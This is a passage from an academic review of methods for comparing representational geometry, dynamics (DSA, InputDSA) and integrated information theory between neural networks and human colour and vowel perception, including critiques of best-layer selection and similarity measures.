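Researchers must also choose a human benchmark for the model. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that they have used standard colour spaces, similarity judgements, colour categories and performance on tasks. These benchmarks can differ, as the LAB colour space and people's ratings do, so a network that doesn't match LAB may still match the ratings.

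### Vowels with a known arrangement

In most fields, nobody knows which geometry is right, so researchers can show that a choice changes the result but not that it makes the result wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem in their vowel study. Phoneticians have long plotted vowels by the two lowest resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, which follow the height and position of the tongue. Distances in this plot gave Khaous and Wisniewski a reference they could fix before looking at any model.

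They used recordings in 15 languages, with five to 28 vowel categories each, and compared the reference with 27 representations of the same recordings. Some came from trained speech and audio networks or audio compression systems, some were spectral features, which describe a sound's frequencies without learning, and nine came from untrained networks. With rank-based RSA, the median score was 0.90 for the trained speech and audio networks, 0.85 for the spectral features and 0.50 for the untrained networks. The trained networks outscored the spectral features by about 9 per cent of the distance from an untrained network's score to a perfect one.

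To find out how much the choice of vowels matters, Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets of five vowel categories from the 28 in English. For each set, they measured how much better a speech network called HuBERT matched the reference than one kind of spectral feature did. The average advantage was 0.0545. But two researchers who each picked five categories at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, over two and a half times the average advantage itself. For many sets, the spectral features would match the reference better than HuBERT. Allowing only sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the variation by only about a fifth.

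The number of categories had no measurable effect on the average advantage, which stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 from five categories to all 28. Larger sets gave more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.023 for 20 categories compared with 0.144 for five, partly because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 share at least 12 categories.

With colours, similarly, a system that registers only lightness could match people perfectly on a set of greys and fail completely on hues of equal lightness. On Fleming and Shea's whole-structure view, any set of stimuli is a sample from a larger structure, so a researcher should sample the whole range and check whether the result holds for different subsets. Avoiding evenly spaced hues, which have symmetries, is not enough. Khaous and Wisniewski found that four measures of how well a set covered the vowel plot explained only about a tenth of the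 variation in the advantage, so they recommend reporting every category.

Grouping also affects the scores. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every representation's score, but by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest and 0.03 for the six strongest, so it made the weak ones look better than they were. Clark's rule for building a quality space, which merges only stimuli that the subject can't tell apart, gives structuralists a principled way to group them. But two subjects may differ in what they can tell apart. Merging reds and greens that colour-blind people confuse would hide a difference between these people and those with typical vision.

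The table shows how much several choices changed the trained networks' advantage over the spectral features, as a percentage of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The advantage itself was 9.4 per cent.

| Choice | Alternatives | Change in advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels | 25th and 75th percentile of random sets | 10.7 | 9.5 to 12.1 |
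| Shortest vowel included | No minimum, or 100 milliseconds | 8.6 | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| Grouping of English vowels | 28 categories or 12 | 8.3 | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Distance | Straight-line or angle-based | 7.2 | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Layer | Best layer or a fixed relative depth | −4.9 | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| Averaging within a category | Mean or median | 0.8 | −2.5 to 4.0 |

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of categories stands out from the rest. The intervals don't fully support this ranking, because the interval for the choice of categories reflects repeated draws from one language, while most of the others reflect differences among languages. The results on which vowels to include and how to group them come from English alone, the only language in the study with enough categories for such tests. The effects may also differ in size for colour.

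Changing the measure mattered less in this study. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Some of this agreement was to be expected, since any reasonable measure will tend to rank untrained networks below trained ones. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlations were lower, between 0.78 and 0.91.

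Rankings of those 16 representations were also similar across different sets of vowels when the sets were large enough. Rankings from two random sets of 14 English vowels had an average correlation of 0.84, but for sets of five it was only 0.31. A researcher with 14 categories may therefore be able to say which model is closest to the reference, even without knowing exactly how much closer it is than the others.

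### Why the best layer scores too well

Many researchers compute a score for every layer of a network and report the highest. This favours networks with many layers, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose every layer of a 25-layer network has a true score of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer will score about 0.84 on average, while a one-layer system with the same true score will average 0.80. The scores of neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Gröger and colleagues corrected for the same effect in pairs of networks.

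HuBERT has 25 layers to choose from, and the spectral features have only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that picking the best layer accounts for 46 per cent of the trained networks' reported advantage.

They found a larger effect with computer-generated images, whose true arrangement they knew exactly from the factors used to generate them. They compared each of three trained image networks with four simple baselines, making 12 comparisons. A baseline rivalled a trained network in one comparison when they used each network's best layer, and in five when they used the same relative depth for every network. At that fixed depth, raw pixels scored higher than all three trained networks. Fixing the depth can be unfair in the other direction, since different networks may do similar work at different depths. When they chose each network's layer using the other test conditions, a baseline rivalled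 a trained network in three comparisons.

### Colour in the layers of a language model

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) show in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* that the measured similarity between a model's colour representations and the LAB colour space can depend heavily on the layer. They gave six models thousands of colour descriptions written by people and used CKA to compare the activity in each layer with LAB. For English descriptions, the similarity peaked within the first few layers and had fallen by about 80 per cent by the last.

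The number of descriptions affects the size of this drop. With random samples of 122 descriptions, Loyola and colleagues found a drop of about 33 to 65 per cent, depending on the model. One likely reason is that CKA's chance baseline rises when there are fewer items, which can raise the score of a layer that matches poorly. Pooling activity by averaging over all the words in a description gave consistent results, but using only the last position gave unstable ones.

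In three of the five models tested on these smaller samples, the best match was at layer 0, which holds the stored vectors for pieces of words before the model processes them further. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so averaging the vectors within each description places the two close together. This may help to explain why descriptions containing a basic colour term matched LAB three to four times as well as others, such as "shark skin". Choosing the best-matching layer in one of these three models would therefore mean comparing human colour experience with stored vectors that the model has not yet processed.

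The models may still have colour structure in their last layers, even though the match there is poor. A language model's final layers prepare its choice of the next word. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that geometry driven by the output label is generally strongest near the end of a network, while structure reflecting meaning can remain visible in earlier layers. If the final layers place any two inputs that lead to different next words equally far apart, they will separate similar colours as widely as dissimilar ones.

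Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell warm colours from cool ones, and the best reached 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6 of the model Mistral. They say that the match with LAB peaks at the same layer, but in their samples of 122 descriptions Mistral's match peaked at layer 0. Across models and tasks, only 15 of the 120 correlations between geometric match and accuracy were statistically significant. The layer that best matches human colour space may therefore not be the one where a classifier can most easily read colour.

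### What can later stages read out?

Some researchers care about geometry because it determines what later stages of processing can extract. A linear readout adds up the responses of many neurons with fixed weights, as a single neuron in the next stage might. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures how well such readouts agree between two systems.

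Let *z* be a target that assigns a number to each stimulus, such as its lightness. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that make the readout follow *z* as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For the system with centred responses *X*, the resulting output is proportional to *XX*ᵀ*z*, which is *Kz* in the earlier notation. For the other system, it is proportional to *Lz*. The agreement between these two outputs is their inner product, *z*ᵀ*KLz*. If we average this over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and equally variable, we get

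average of *z*ᵀ*KLz* = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ,

up to a constant. The right side is the numerator of CKA, and the denominator rescales the result so that identical systems score 1.

Two systems can still have a high score when one lacks information that the other has. In the earlier example, the system with both lightness and hue had a CKA of 0.99 with the system that had only lightness, but no readout can recover hue from the second. Their readouts agree on average because the penalty on weights makes both follow lightness, the direction with the most variation. The average also gives arbitrary targets as much weight as lightness or hue. Harvey and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of targets instead. A structuralist could choose the targets that best predict similarity judgements.

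Procrustes distance is a stricter measure. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised systems is small, their readouts differ little on average. But systems whose readouts differ little on average can still have a large Procrustes distance if the differences between them are spread over many directions.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, object that such measures ignore how neurons divide up the work. They examine this by treating each neuron as a point and placing neurons that respond to similar stimuli close together. The neurons may then form separate clusters of specialists or a continuous cloud. In their main test, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some of the networks they added a penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits, which left accuracy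 at about 98.5 per cent. They then compared both kinds with ordinary networks:

| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity of the neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The first three measures showed no significant difference between the two kinds of network. The last measure showed a large difference, but it compares arrangements of neurons, whereas the GWOT studies of colour compare arrangements of stimuli. The networks also behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary networks averaged 32 per cent accuracy and the specialised ones 28 per cent.

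This is a good reason not to infer that two networks work the same way because their stimuli have the same geometry, but it doesn't show that RSA measures geometry badly. Rotating a system's responses changes what each neuron responds to but leaves every straight-line distance between stimuli unchanged. If felt similarity follows those distances, a structuralist should ignore the change in the neurons. The result with blurred digits also suggests that a wider set of stimuli might have revealed a difference in geometry.

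Bertram and colleagues' other finding is more troublesome for structuralists. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to bring most of the scores close to their maximum. Many different groups of neurons may therefore have nearly the same geometry, so we can't tell from a good match which groups matter for experience.

### Choosing a geometry on principle

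Structuralists don't require two people to match in all their geometries, although that standard would avoid having to choose among them. The responses in V1, for example, don't form the hue circle, and Fink and colleagues take this as a reason to look for the basis of colour experience elsewhere. If some of the brain's geometries have no bearing on what colours look like, the same may be true of the geometries of some of a network's layers.

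Another option is to compare the geometry available to later processing. Harvey and colleagues describe a common premise that whatever a linear readout can extract from one stage is readily accessible to the next. This criterion would exclude information that no later stage could extract, but it doesn't narrow the choice of layer much, because each layer of a network passes its output to the next. It may also favour the wrong brain area, since Brouwer and Heeger's program identified colours better from V1 than from V4.

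A structuralist has a better reason to choose the geometry that underlies the system's similarity judgements. We learn about people's quality spaces mainly from their judgements, so this choice treats people and machines alike. But it would miss any experience that doesn't affect judgements, and it would include knowledge that affects judgements without being part of experience.

To find this geometry, researchers have to intervene on the network, because activity can correlate with judgements without causing them. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes such interventions on models that process both images and text. Steering a model's activity with the vector for a colour reliably changed the colour the model reported, whatever the shape of the object. To show that the geometry of this activity also drives similarity judgements, one would have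 to move the response to red slightly towards orange and check whether the model then rates red and orange as more alike.

### When ratings and activity differ

Asking a model for ratings avoids having to choose a layer but doesn't reveal the model's internal geometry. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) treats such ratings as evidence of underlying representations rather than direct measures of them, much as psychologists treat human ratings. The close match that *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* found between GPT-4 and people was between their ratings.

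*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the geometry of models' answers with their internal geometry in eight language models, using 5,000 common nouns. In one task, a model saw a word and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the other, it named five words it associated with the given word. The researchers counted two words as similar if they led to similar answers, and used RSA to compare these similarities with those in the model's internal activity. Averaged over models and layers, the correlation was 0.43 for the first task and 0.18 for the second. A model's internal geometry was much closer to the average geometry of the other models, with a correlation of 0.74.

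Part of the mismatch is probably noise, because in the first task a model judged each candidate for a given word only once, and in the second most words never came up as answers to one another. But the difference between the tasks shows that a model's judgements, like its activity, don't have a single structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that structures estimated from a model's answers depended more on the task than those estimated from people's. The models in that study are now old, so this gap between models and people may have changed.

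The wording of the prompt can also affect the measured geometry. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave pairs of rock photographs lower similarity ratings than people did, so the researchers tried a second prompt saying that most ratings should be near the middle of the scale. If such a prompt changes the ratings but keeps their order, rank-based RSA will give the same result, but GWOT may not. If it also changes which pairs the model rates as more alike, the RSA result can change too.

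Choosing the combination of layer, task and prompt that best matches people assumes what the comparison is supposed to establish. If a researcher searches a network for the layer most like human colour space, finding a similar one is weak evidence that the network as a whole shares our structure, because the search ignores every layer that differs. Testing the chosen layer on new colours, as one would test a fitted map, corrects for chance matches, but it doesn't show that this layer, rather than another, is the one that matters.

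To find the basis of colour experience in the brain, Fink and colleagues look for the area that best matches a person's colour experience. This is not the same mistake, because they already know that the person has such experience and roughly what its structure is. When we compare a network with people, we are still trying to find out the network's structure. The corresponding procedure is to choose the layer that best explains the network's own judgements, without looking at human data, and only then to compare that layer with people.

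Even this procedure may not single out a layer. Schiekiera and colleagues found that activity matched the models' choices best about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the word appeared in a question about its meaning or in the instructions for one of the tasks. When they averaged activity over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, the best match was about 72 per cent of the way through. These are only correlations, and the researchers say that testing whether the activity causes the judgements would require modifying the activity.

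## Should dynamics be compared instead of static geometry?

Researchers usually compute a dissimilarity matrix from responses at one moment or from responses averaged over a period. But experience unfolds in time, and such a matrix doesn't record which states come before and after each one. Two systems can have the same arrangement of states but move through it by different rules, or follow the same rule even though their arrangements have different shapes. Some neuroscientists therefore compare systems by their dynamics, the rules that take each state to the next.

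### A circling system and a decaying one

Suppose two systems have two neurons each, and four colours put both in the same starting states: red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). The colours then disappear. In the circling system, the state makes a quarter-turn around (0, 0) every second. In the decaying system, the state moves straight towards (0, 0), halving its distance every second.

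| Seconds | Red, circling | Red, decaying | Red–yellow distance, circling | Red–yellow distance, decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0.25, 0) | 1.41 | 0.35 |

At the start, the distances between colour states are the same in both systems. The decaying system's distances then shrink but keep the same proportions, so RSA, linear CKA and scaled Procrustes give a perfect score at every moment. Yet after one second, the red state in the circling system has moved to where the yellow state began, while in the decaying system it has only faded.

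A researcher could detect this difference by treating each colour at each moment as a separate item. Red at the start and red a second later are 1.41 apart in the circling system and 0.5 apart in the decaying one. But this method compares only the paths the systems happened to take, and different rules can produce the same path if the systems receive different inputs.

### Topological conjugacy

Let *f* be the rule that takes each state of one system to its next state, and *g* the corresponding rule for another system. The systems are topologically conjugate if there is a one-to-one matching *h* between their states, continuous in both directions, such that

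*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

If two systems are conjugate, taking a step in the first and then finding the matching state gives the same result as finding the matching state first and then taking a step in the second. The circling and decaying systems are not conjugate. Every state in the circling system returns to its starting point after four steps, so its partner would have to do the same, but in the decaying system only (0, 0) does.

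An isometry between two systems preserves the distances between states, but not necessarily the rule that takes each state to the next. A conjugacy preserves the rule but can change the distances. Suppose the states of two systems lie on a line, and at every step one system divides its state by two and the other divides its state by eight. Matching each state *x* of the first with *x*³ in the second is a conjugacy, because (*x*/2)³ = *x*³/8. But this matching takes the evenly spaced states 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 8 and 27. Conjugate systems can therefore decay at different rates, but their cycles must take the same number of steps, so a system that cycles in six steps is not conjugate to one that cycles in four.

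### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to estimate from recordings how far two systems are from being conjugate. It has three steps:

1. **Delay coordinates.** The researcher combines each measurement with several earlier ones. Suppose we record only the first neuron of the circling system after it sees red. The readings are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and so on. A reading of 0 doesn't tell us whether −1 or 1 comes next, but together with the reading before it, it does.
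2. **A linear operator.** The researcher keeps the main directions of variation in these coordinates and finds the matrix *A* that best predicts each step from the previous one. In the example, the pair (now, before) becomes (−before, now), so *A* is a quarter-turn, even though we recorded only one neuron. For nonlinear systems, the method relies on Bernard Koopman's discovery in 1931 that a system's rule becomes linear if one describes the system by enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many.
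3. **Alignment.** The researcher looks for the rotation or reflection *C* that brings the two operators closest together:

DSA = min over *C* of ‖*A*₁ − *CA*₂*C*⁻¹‖.

Ordinary Procrustes applies one rotation to a set of points, but here *C* appears twice because a change of coordinates affects both the state before a step and the state after it. The decaying system's operator multiplies every state by 0.5, and no choice of *C* changes this operator. Its DSA distance from the circling system is therefore √2.5, or about 1.58.

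Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on recurrent networks, in which feedback between units makes each state depend on the last. They trained 240 networks to remember the latest pulse, −1 or 1, on each of three channels. Networks with different designs had differently shaped activity, and a classifier could accurately identify the design from Procrustes distances. With DSA, the distances were close to zero and the classifier did little better than chance. This was the right result, because all the networks solve the task with eight stable states, one for each possible memory, arranged like the corners of a cube.

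They also tested the opposite case with three kinds of noisy network. One kind had two stable states, another a line of stable states, and the last a single stable state. The inputs made all three follow the same average paths. A classifier could identify the kind of network almost perfectly from DSA distances, but not from Procrustes distances.

A further test used a network whose activity moves around a ring. Bending the ring out of its plane left the DSA distance between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to π. Cutting the ring to make a line raised the distance to nearly π/2.

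### Separating the rule from the input

The circling and decaying systems show how inputs can hide a difference in rules. From (1, 0), the decaying system would move to (0.5, 0) on its own, but an input of (−0.5, 1) takes it to (0, 1), where the circling system also goes. With a suitable input at every step, it will follow the whole circle.

Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, explain why average paths can't reveal such a difference in a linear system. If *m*(*t*) is the average state at time *t*, *A* the system's own rule and *b*(*t*) the input, then

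*m*(*t*) = *Am*(*t* − 1) + *b*(*t*).

The average path depends only on the sum of the two terms, so a different rule with a different input can produce the same path. Noise can help tell the two systems apart. If noise moves both from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the circling system will still be 0.1 away from its usual path a second later, but the decaying system, with its input unchanged, will be only 0.05 away.

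According to *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, measures that compare both the average and the spread of noisy responses can distinguish dynamics without explicitly accounting for time. But these measures can fail. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues built three systems with different dynamics and adjusted the input and noise until the averages and spread matched at every moment. Only the correlations between moments still differed. Their own distance measure, which compares these correlations, distinguished the systems. DSA also distinguished them with well-chosen settings, but could fail with others.

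DSA's main settings are the number of delays and the number of directions to keep. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) chooses the number of directions automatically and speeds up the alignment.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, add a matrix *B* for the effect of the input *u*, so the fitted model becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

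They then align the sequences *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on, which give the system's state at successive steps after a pulse of input. In the circling system the pulse keeps going round, while in the decaying system it fades away.

To test the method, Huang and colleagues combined two internal rules with two ways of receiving input, and observed only two of each system's 20 dimensions. In one example, they scored how well the distances grouped systems with the same internal rule, where 1 is perfect. InputDSA scored 0.94, and a version of the original DSA scored 0.60. The inputs have to vary enough for the method to work. If the input is always the same linear function of the state and there is no noise, *A* and *B* can't be separated from the data.

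Separating a system's internal rules from the effects of its inputs can change what a researcher concludes. In a post, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe artificial flies that learned to track a smell to its source. The five most successful differed from the five least successful in how their inputs affected them, but not significantly in their internal rules. A structuralist about colour has to decide whether both input effects and internal rules count. People can dream in colour when no light is driving the visual system, which is some reason to give the internal rules more weight.

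### Does DSA detect conjugacy?

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that a DSA distance of 0 is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. The systems that reduce their states to a half and an eighth at each step show why it isn't necessary. They are conjugate, but their fitted operators are the numbers 0.5 and 0.125, so their DSA distance is 0.375. The distance isn't 0 because DSA allows only rotations and reflections, while the matching between these systems stretches the line unevenly.

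Godara and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. They took a system whose states converge to a point and relabelled those states with increasingly wavy functions, without changing the underlying rule. The rescaled DSA distance rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. DSA is therefore not nearly invariant under every deformation, though it was when Ostrow and colleagues bent the ring.

Comparing Koopman operators can also produce a false match. Suppose one system's states are endless sequences of two symbols, and its rule shifts each sequence by one place. A second system does the same with three symbols. One can align their exact Koopman operators perfectly, but the systems are not conjugate, because the shift leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system (those that repeat one symbol forever) and three in the second.

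Godara and colleagues propose a method that is limited to alignments that some relabelling of states could produce. In the test with wavy functions, the distance it measured never exceeded about 0.08. However, they had given it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, an advantage that a researcher comparing two brains would not have. Their criticism also applies to the faster version of DSA, because that version searches for the same kind of alignment.

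### Comparing geometry and dynamics together

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) take a different approach in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. Their metric similarity analysis (MSA) treats time as one more coordinate. It compares how far a system's state moves when the stimulus changes slightly or a moment passes, and the angles between these movements. If we filled in the hues between the four colours, a small change of hue and the passing of a moment would move the circling system's state in the same direction. In the decaying system, the two movements would be at right angles.

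Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained recurrent networks and state-space models, a type of network built from linear dynamics, to remember two angles. The measures disagreed about how similar the models were:

- RSA rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models.
- DSA rated untrained recurrent networks as most similar to trained state-space models.
- MSA gave similarities that followed both the type of model and whether it was trained.

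The researchers had reason to expect the two types to differ, because linear dynamics can't create a ring of stable states to store an angle. But none of the models' similarities were checked against judgements of how anything looks, so this doesn't show that MSA is the right measure for a structuralist. MSA is also hard to apply to a brain, because it requires knowing the network's function or fitting one to densely sampled data.

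Comparing geometry and comparing dynamics can therefore give opposite results for the same systems. Ordinary training produced the networks that remembered pulses, which had the same dynamics but different geometries. The clearest cases of the reverse, with the same geometry but different dynamics, were the noisy networks with equal average paths, which existed only because researchers had tuned their inputs. None of these experiments compared colour experience, so they don't show how often the choice between geometry and dynamics would matter there.

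### Does similarity depend on paths?

The case for comparing only states is that people who rate how similar two coloured discs are seem to compare how the colours look, not what they would turn into. If red looks like orange now, it's hard to see how it could look less like orange just because the brain's activity will develop differently afterwards. On this view, the circling and decaying systems start with the same colour structure, then differ in which experiences follow.

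One reason to include paths is that some experiences are experiences of change. A rising tone and a falling tone can pass through the same pitches but sound different. Even the response to a steady red builds up and dies away, so a researcher who measures it at one moment has picked a point on a path. Dynamics also supply relations in time, which Lyre uses to answer Newman's objection.

Someone who prefers to compare states can answer the point about tones by treating each whole tone as one item in a dissimilarity matrix. The comparison then includes the path the system follows, but not the rule that produces it. The decaying system with added input follows the same path as the circling system and differs only in how it would have responded to a nudge. Anyone who thinks this difference affects experience needs a theory on which unrealised possibilities matter, such as one based on causal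 structure.

Neither side has a good reason to replace geometry with conjugacy. Like topological equivalence, conjugacy permits uneven stretching, so it can ignore which colours are more alike. A structuralist who thinks dynamics matter should instead require one matching that preserves both distances and the rule:

*d*′(*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*) and *h*(*f*(*a*)) = *g*(*h*(*a*)).

The result also depends on whether the matching has to preserve labels. Suppose two systems circle in opposite directions, so that red moves towards yellow in one and towards blue in the other. DSA gives them a distance of 0 because a reflection aligns their operators. But that reflection pairs yellow with blue, so if each colour has to match itself, the two systems have different dynamics.

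### Which time counts?

A feedforward network passes activity once from input to output. Each layer has a geometry, but no rule acts repeatedly on the same units within a pass, so there are no recurrent dynamics to compare. If sharing a structure of experience requires dynamics, such a network can't share ours unless some other process counts as its dynamics.

One could count each layer of a feedforward network as a time step, but each layer applies a different rule, whereas DSA fits a single operator. In some of their tests, Ostrow and colleagues instead treated training as time. A classifier identified the learning rule from how image networks changed during training, with 88.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent in earlier work. Feedforward networks can therefore have informative dynamics, but these are dynamics of learning, and two people can presumably see red alike after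 learning about colours in different ways.

A language model that generates text step by step offers more choices:

| One step of time | What changes | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| A layer | Activity during one pass | Differs from layer to layer |
| A token (a word or part of one) | The text so far and the activity it produces | The same trained network each time |
| A training update | The network's weights | The training procedure |

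Token-by-token generation is the closest match to a recurrent system, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Ostrow and colleagues say that DSA can be applied to generative transformers, the design behind most language models, but they did not test it on any.

An analyst also has to decide whether the token a model has just produced is an input or part of the system's state. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) studies networks that act in a simulated environment, and treats a network's previous action as an input. Treating tokens the same way puts the feedback loop through the text in *B*, outside the model's own dynamics, whereas counting the token as part of the state puts the loop in *A*.

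Even when it is clear what counts as a step, the length of the step can change the result. Someone who looks at the circling system only every four seconds will see no movement. A second system that turns 45 degrees a second is not conjugate to it when we sample both every second, but the two match perfectly if we sample the second system every two seconds instead. To compare a person with a language model, researchers would have to say how many milliseconds of brain activity correspond to one token, and give a reason for that figure other than that it produces a match.

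## Does experience follow causal structure rather than representational geometry?

Two systems can go through the same sequence of states and still differ in how they would have responded to a disturbance. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others have developed since 2004, is the main theory on which such differences affect experience. According to IIT, what an experience is like depends on how the parts of a system, in their present state, affect one another. If IIT is right, researchers who compare distances between responses are comparing the wrong structure.

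Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from properties they think every experience has, such as being a unified whole made up of related parts, and look for physical systems whose causal powers have the same properties.

### Two units that copy each other

Take two units, A and B, each of which is on or off. At every step, A takes the state that B had, and B takes the state that A had. To describe the pair's causal powers, an experimenter puts it into each possible state and records what happens next:

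| State imposed | Next state |
|---|---|
| Both off | Both off |
| A off, B on | A on, B off |
| A on, B off | A off, B on |
| Both on | Both on |

Each of these transitions has a probability of 1. For a noisy system, the table would list the probability of every possible next state.

Suppose A is now on and B is off. The next state will be A off and B on. IIT measures the strength of this effect as

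*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability of the next state given the present one, and *q* is its average probability if all present states are equally likely. Here *p* is 1 and *q* is 1/4, so the result is 2. The same kind of calculation for the previous state, which was also A off and B on, gives 2 as well.

A system counts as a whole only if it is irreducible, meaning that cutting it into parts would weaken its causes and effects. To test this, one replaces the connections between the parts with random noise and lets *q* be the probability of the predicted state after the cut. Cutting the connection from B to A makes A's next state random, so *q* is 1/2, a loss of 1. Cutting both connections loses 2. The theory uses the cut that loses least relative to the number of connections it severs. Both cuts lose 1 per connection, and ties go to the larger loss, so the pair's integrated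 information, φ, is 2. If A's next state did not depend on B, cutting the connection from B to A would lose nothing, φ would be 0, and the two units would not form a whole.

When several overlapping sets of units are irreducible, only the set with the highest φ can have an experience. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, three units together have a φ of 0.13, but two of them have a φ of 0.17, so the third unit is part of the pair's surroundings.

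The next step is to test every subset of the chosen units in the same way. In the copying pair, A being on means that B was on a step ago and will be on a step from now. Cutting A off from B would halve both probabilities, so A and this cause and effect form what IIT calls a distinction, with a φ of 1. B being off forms another, with "A off" as both its cause and its effect. A and B together don't form a third, because their separate connections already account for everything they do jointly.

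Distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. The copying pair's two distinctions involve different units, so they are not related to each other, though each one's cause overlaps with its own effect. In a ring of three units, B copies A, C copies B and A copies C. If only A is on, B is off because A was off, and C being off will turn A off. B's and C's distinctions both involve A being off, so they are related.

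The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure. The sum of their φ values is Φ, which is 4 for the copying pair. Φ depends heavily on how the units are wired. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 7.65 for six slightly noisy units in a ring, and 6,747 for six units in a more varied lattice, which had 24 distinctions and over 600,000 relations.

### Why would space feel extended?

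Albantakis and colleagues claim that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of an irreducible set of units in its current state. On this view, Φ is the amount of experience, the arrangement of distinctions and relations is its character, and every property of the experience must correspond to a property of the structure.

The most detailed attempt to show such a correspondence is Haun and Tononi's *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019), which concerns visual space. They chose space because introspection reveals parts in it but none in the experience of blue. When we look at an empty sky, we can pick out spots of any size. Every spot partly overlaps others, and both the overlap and the combined area are also spots. Every spot also includes smaller spots or lies within larger ones. Haun and Tononi think these relations make space feel extended.

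Haun and Tononi simulated a row of eight units, each connected to itself and its neighbours, with all eight switched off. Of the 255 possible subsets of units, 133 formed distinctions, and most of these were related to each other as the spots are. For example, the distinctions for CDE and DEF overlap in the distinction for DE and combine into the distinction for CDEF. A network with the same number of connections, wired almost at random, had 153 distinctions, but none met all the conditions for extendedness. Because parts of the visual cortex have grid-like wiring, Haun and Tononi propose that these parts are the basis of spatial experience.

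This is an achievement, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, say that no other major theory of consciousness has a comparable account of space. But the match covers only a few general properties, which is much weaker than a one-to-one correspondence. Nobody can check by introspection whether a patch of sky contains the roughly 870,000 three-way relations that Haun and Tononi found in their row of eight units. Haun and Tononi also introduced the formal treatment of relations in the same paper, so the rules were not fixed before they tried to explain space. Researchers are still working on colour, so the theory doesn't yet specify when two people would have the same experience of red.

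The existing evidence doesn't test the identity claim directly. *Of maps and grids* (Grasso, Haun and Tononi, 2021) cites patients who, after damage to one side of the visual cortex, lose part of space even in imagination and often don't notice anything missing. This supports the idea that the area is necessary for experiencing space. But the damage destroys the area's responses as well as its wiring, so a theory based on representational geometry could also explain the loss.

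Other evidence comes from stimulating people's brains with a magnetic pulse and measuring how varied the electrical response is. The response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts. Barrett and colleagues point out that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably rival theories, also predict this. The method measures how conscious someone is, so it can't compare what two experiences are like. It would be better to test Haun and Tononi's prediction that changing the connections in a grid warps experienced space even if activity stays the same.

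The identity claim itself also faces objections. Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a grid of inactive logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is big enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that its experience would be of an empty, unchanging space, however large the grid. This makes the result less absurd, but on their account a grid that does nothing still has an experience.

Kleiner, in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, questions whether a cause-effect structure is physical, since its quantities appear nowhere else in physical science. If it isn't, his warning against defining one structure to suit another would apply to IIT. Albantakis and colleagues would answer that they calculate the structure from transition probabilities, which are measurable by intervening on the system. Those probabilities constrain the structure, but the formulas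 for φ still come from the theory.

### Equal responses, different causes

A representational geometry and a cause-effect structure differ in several ways:

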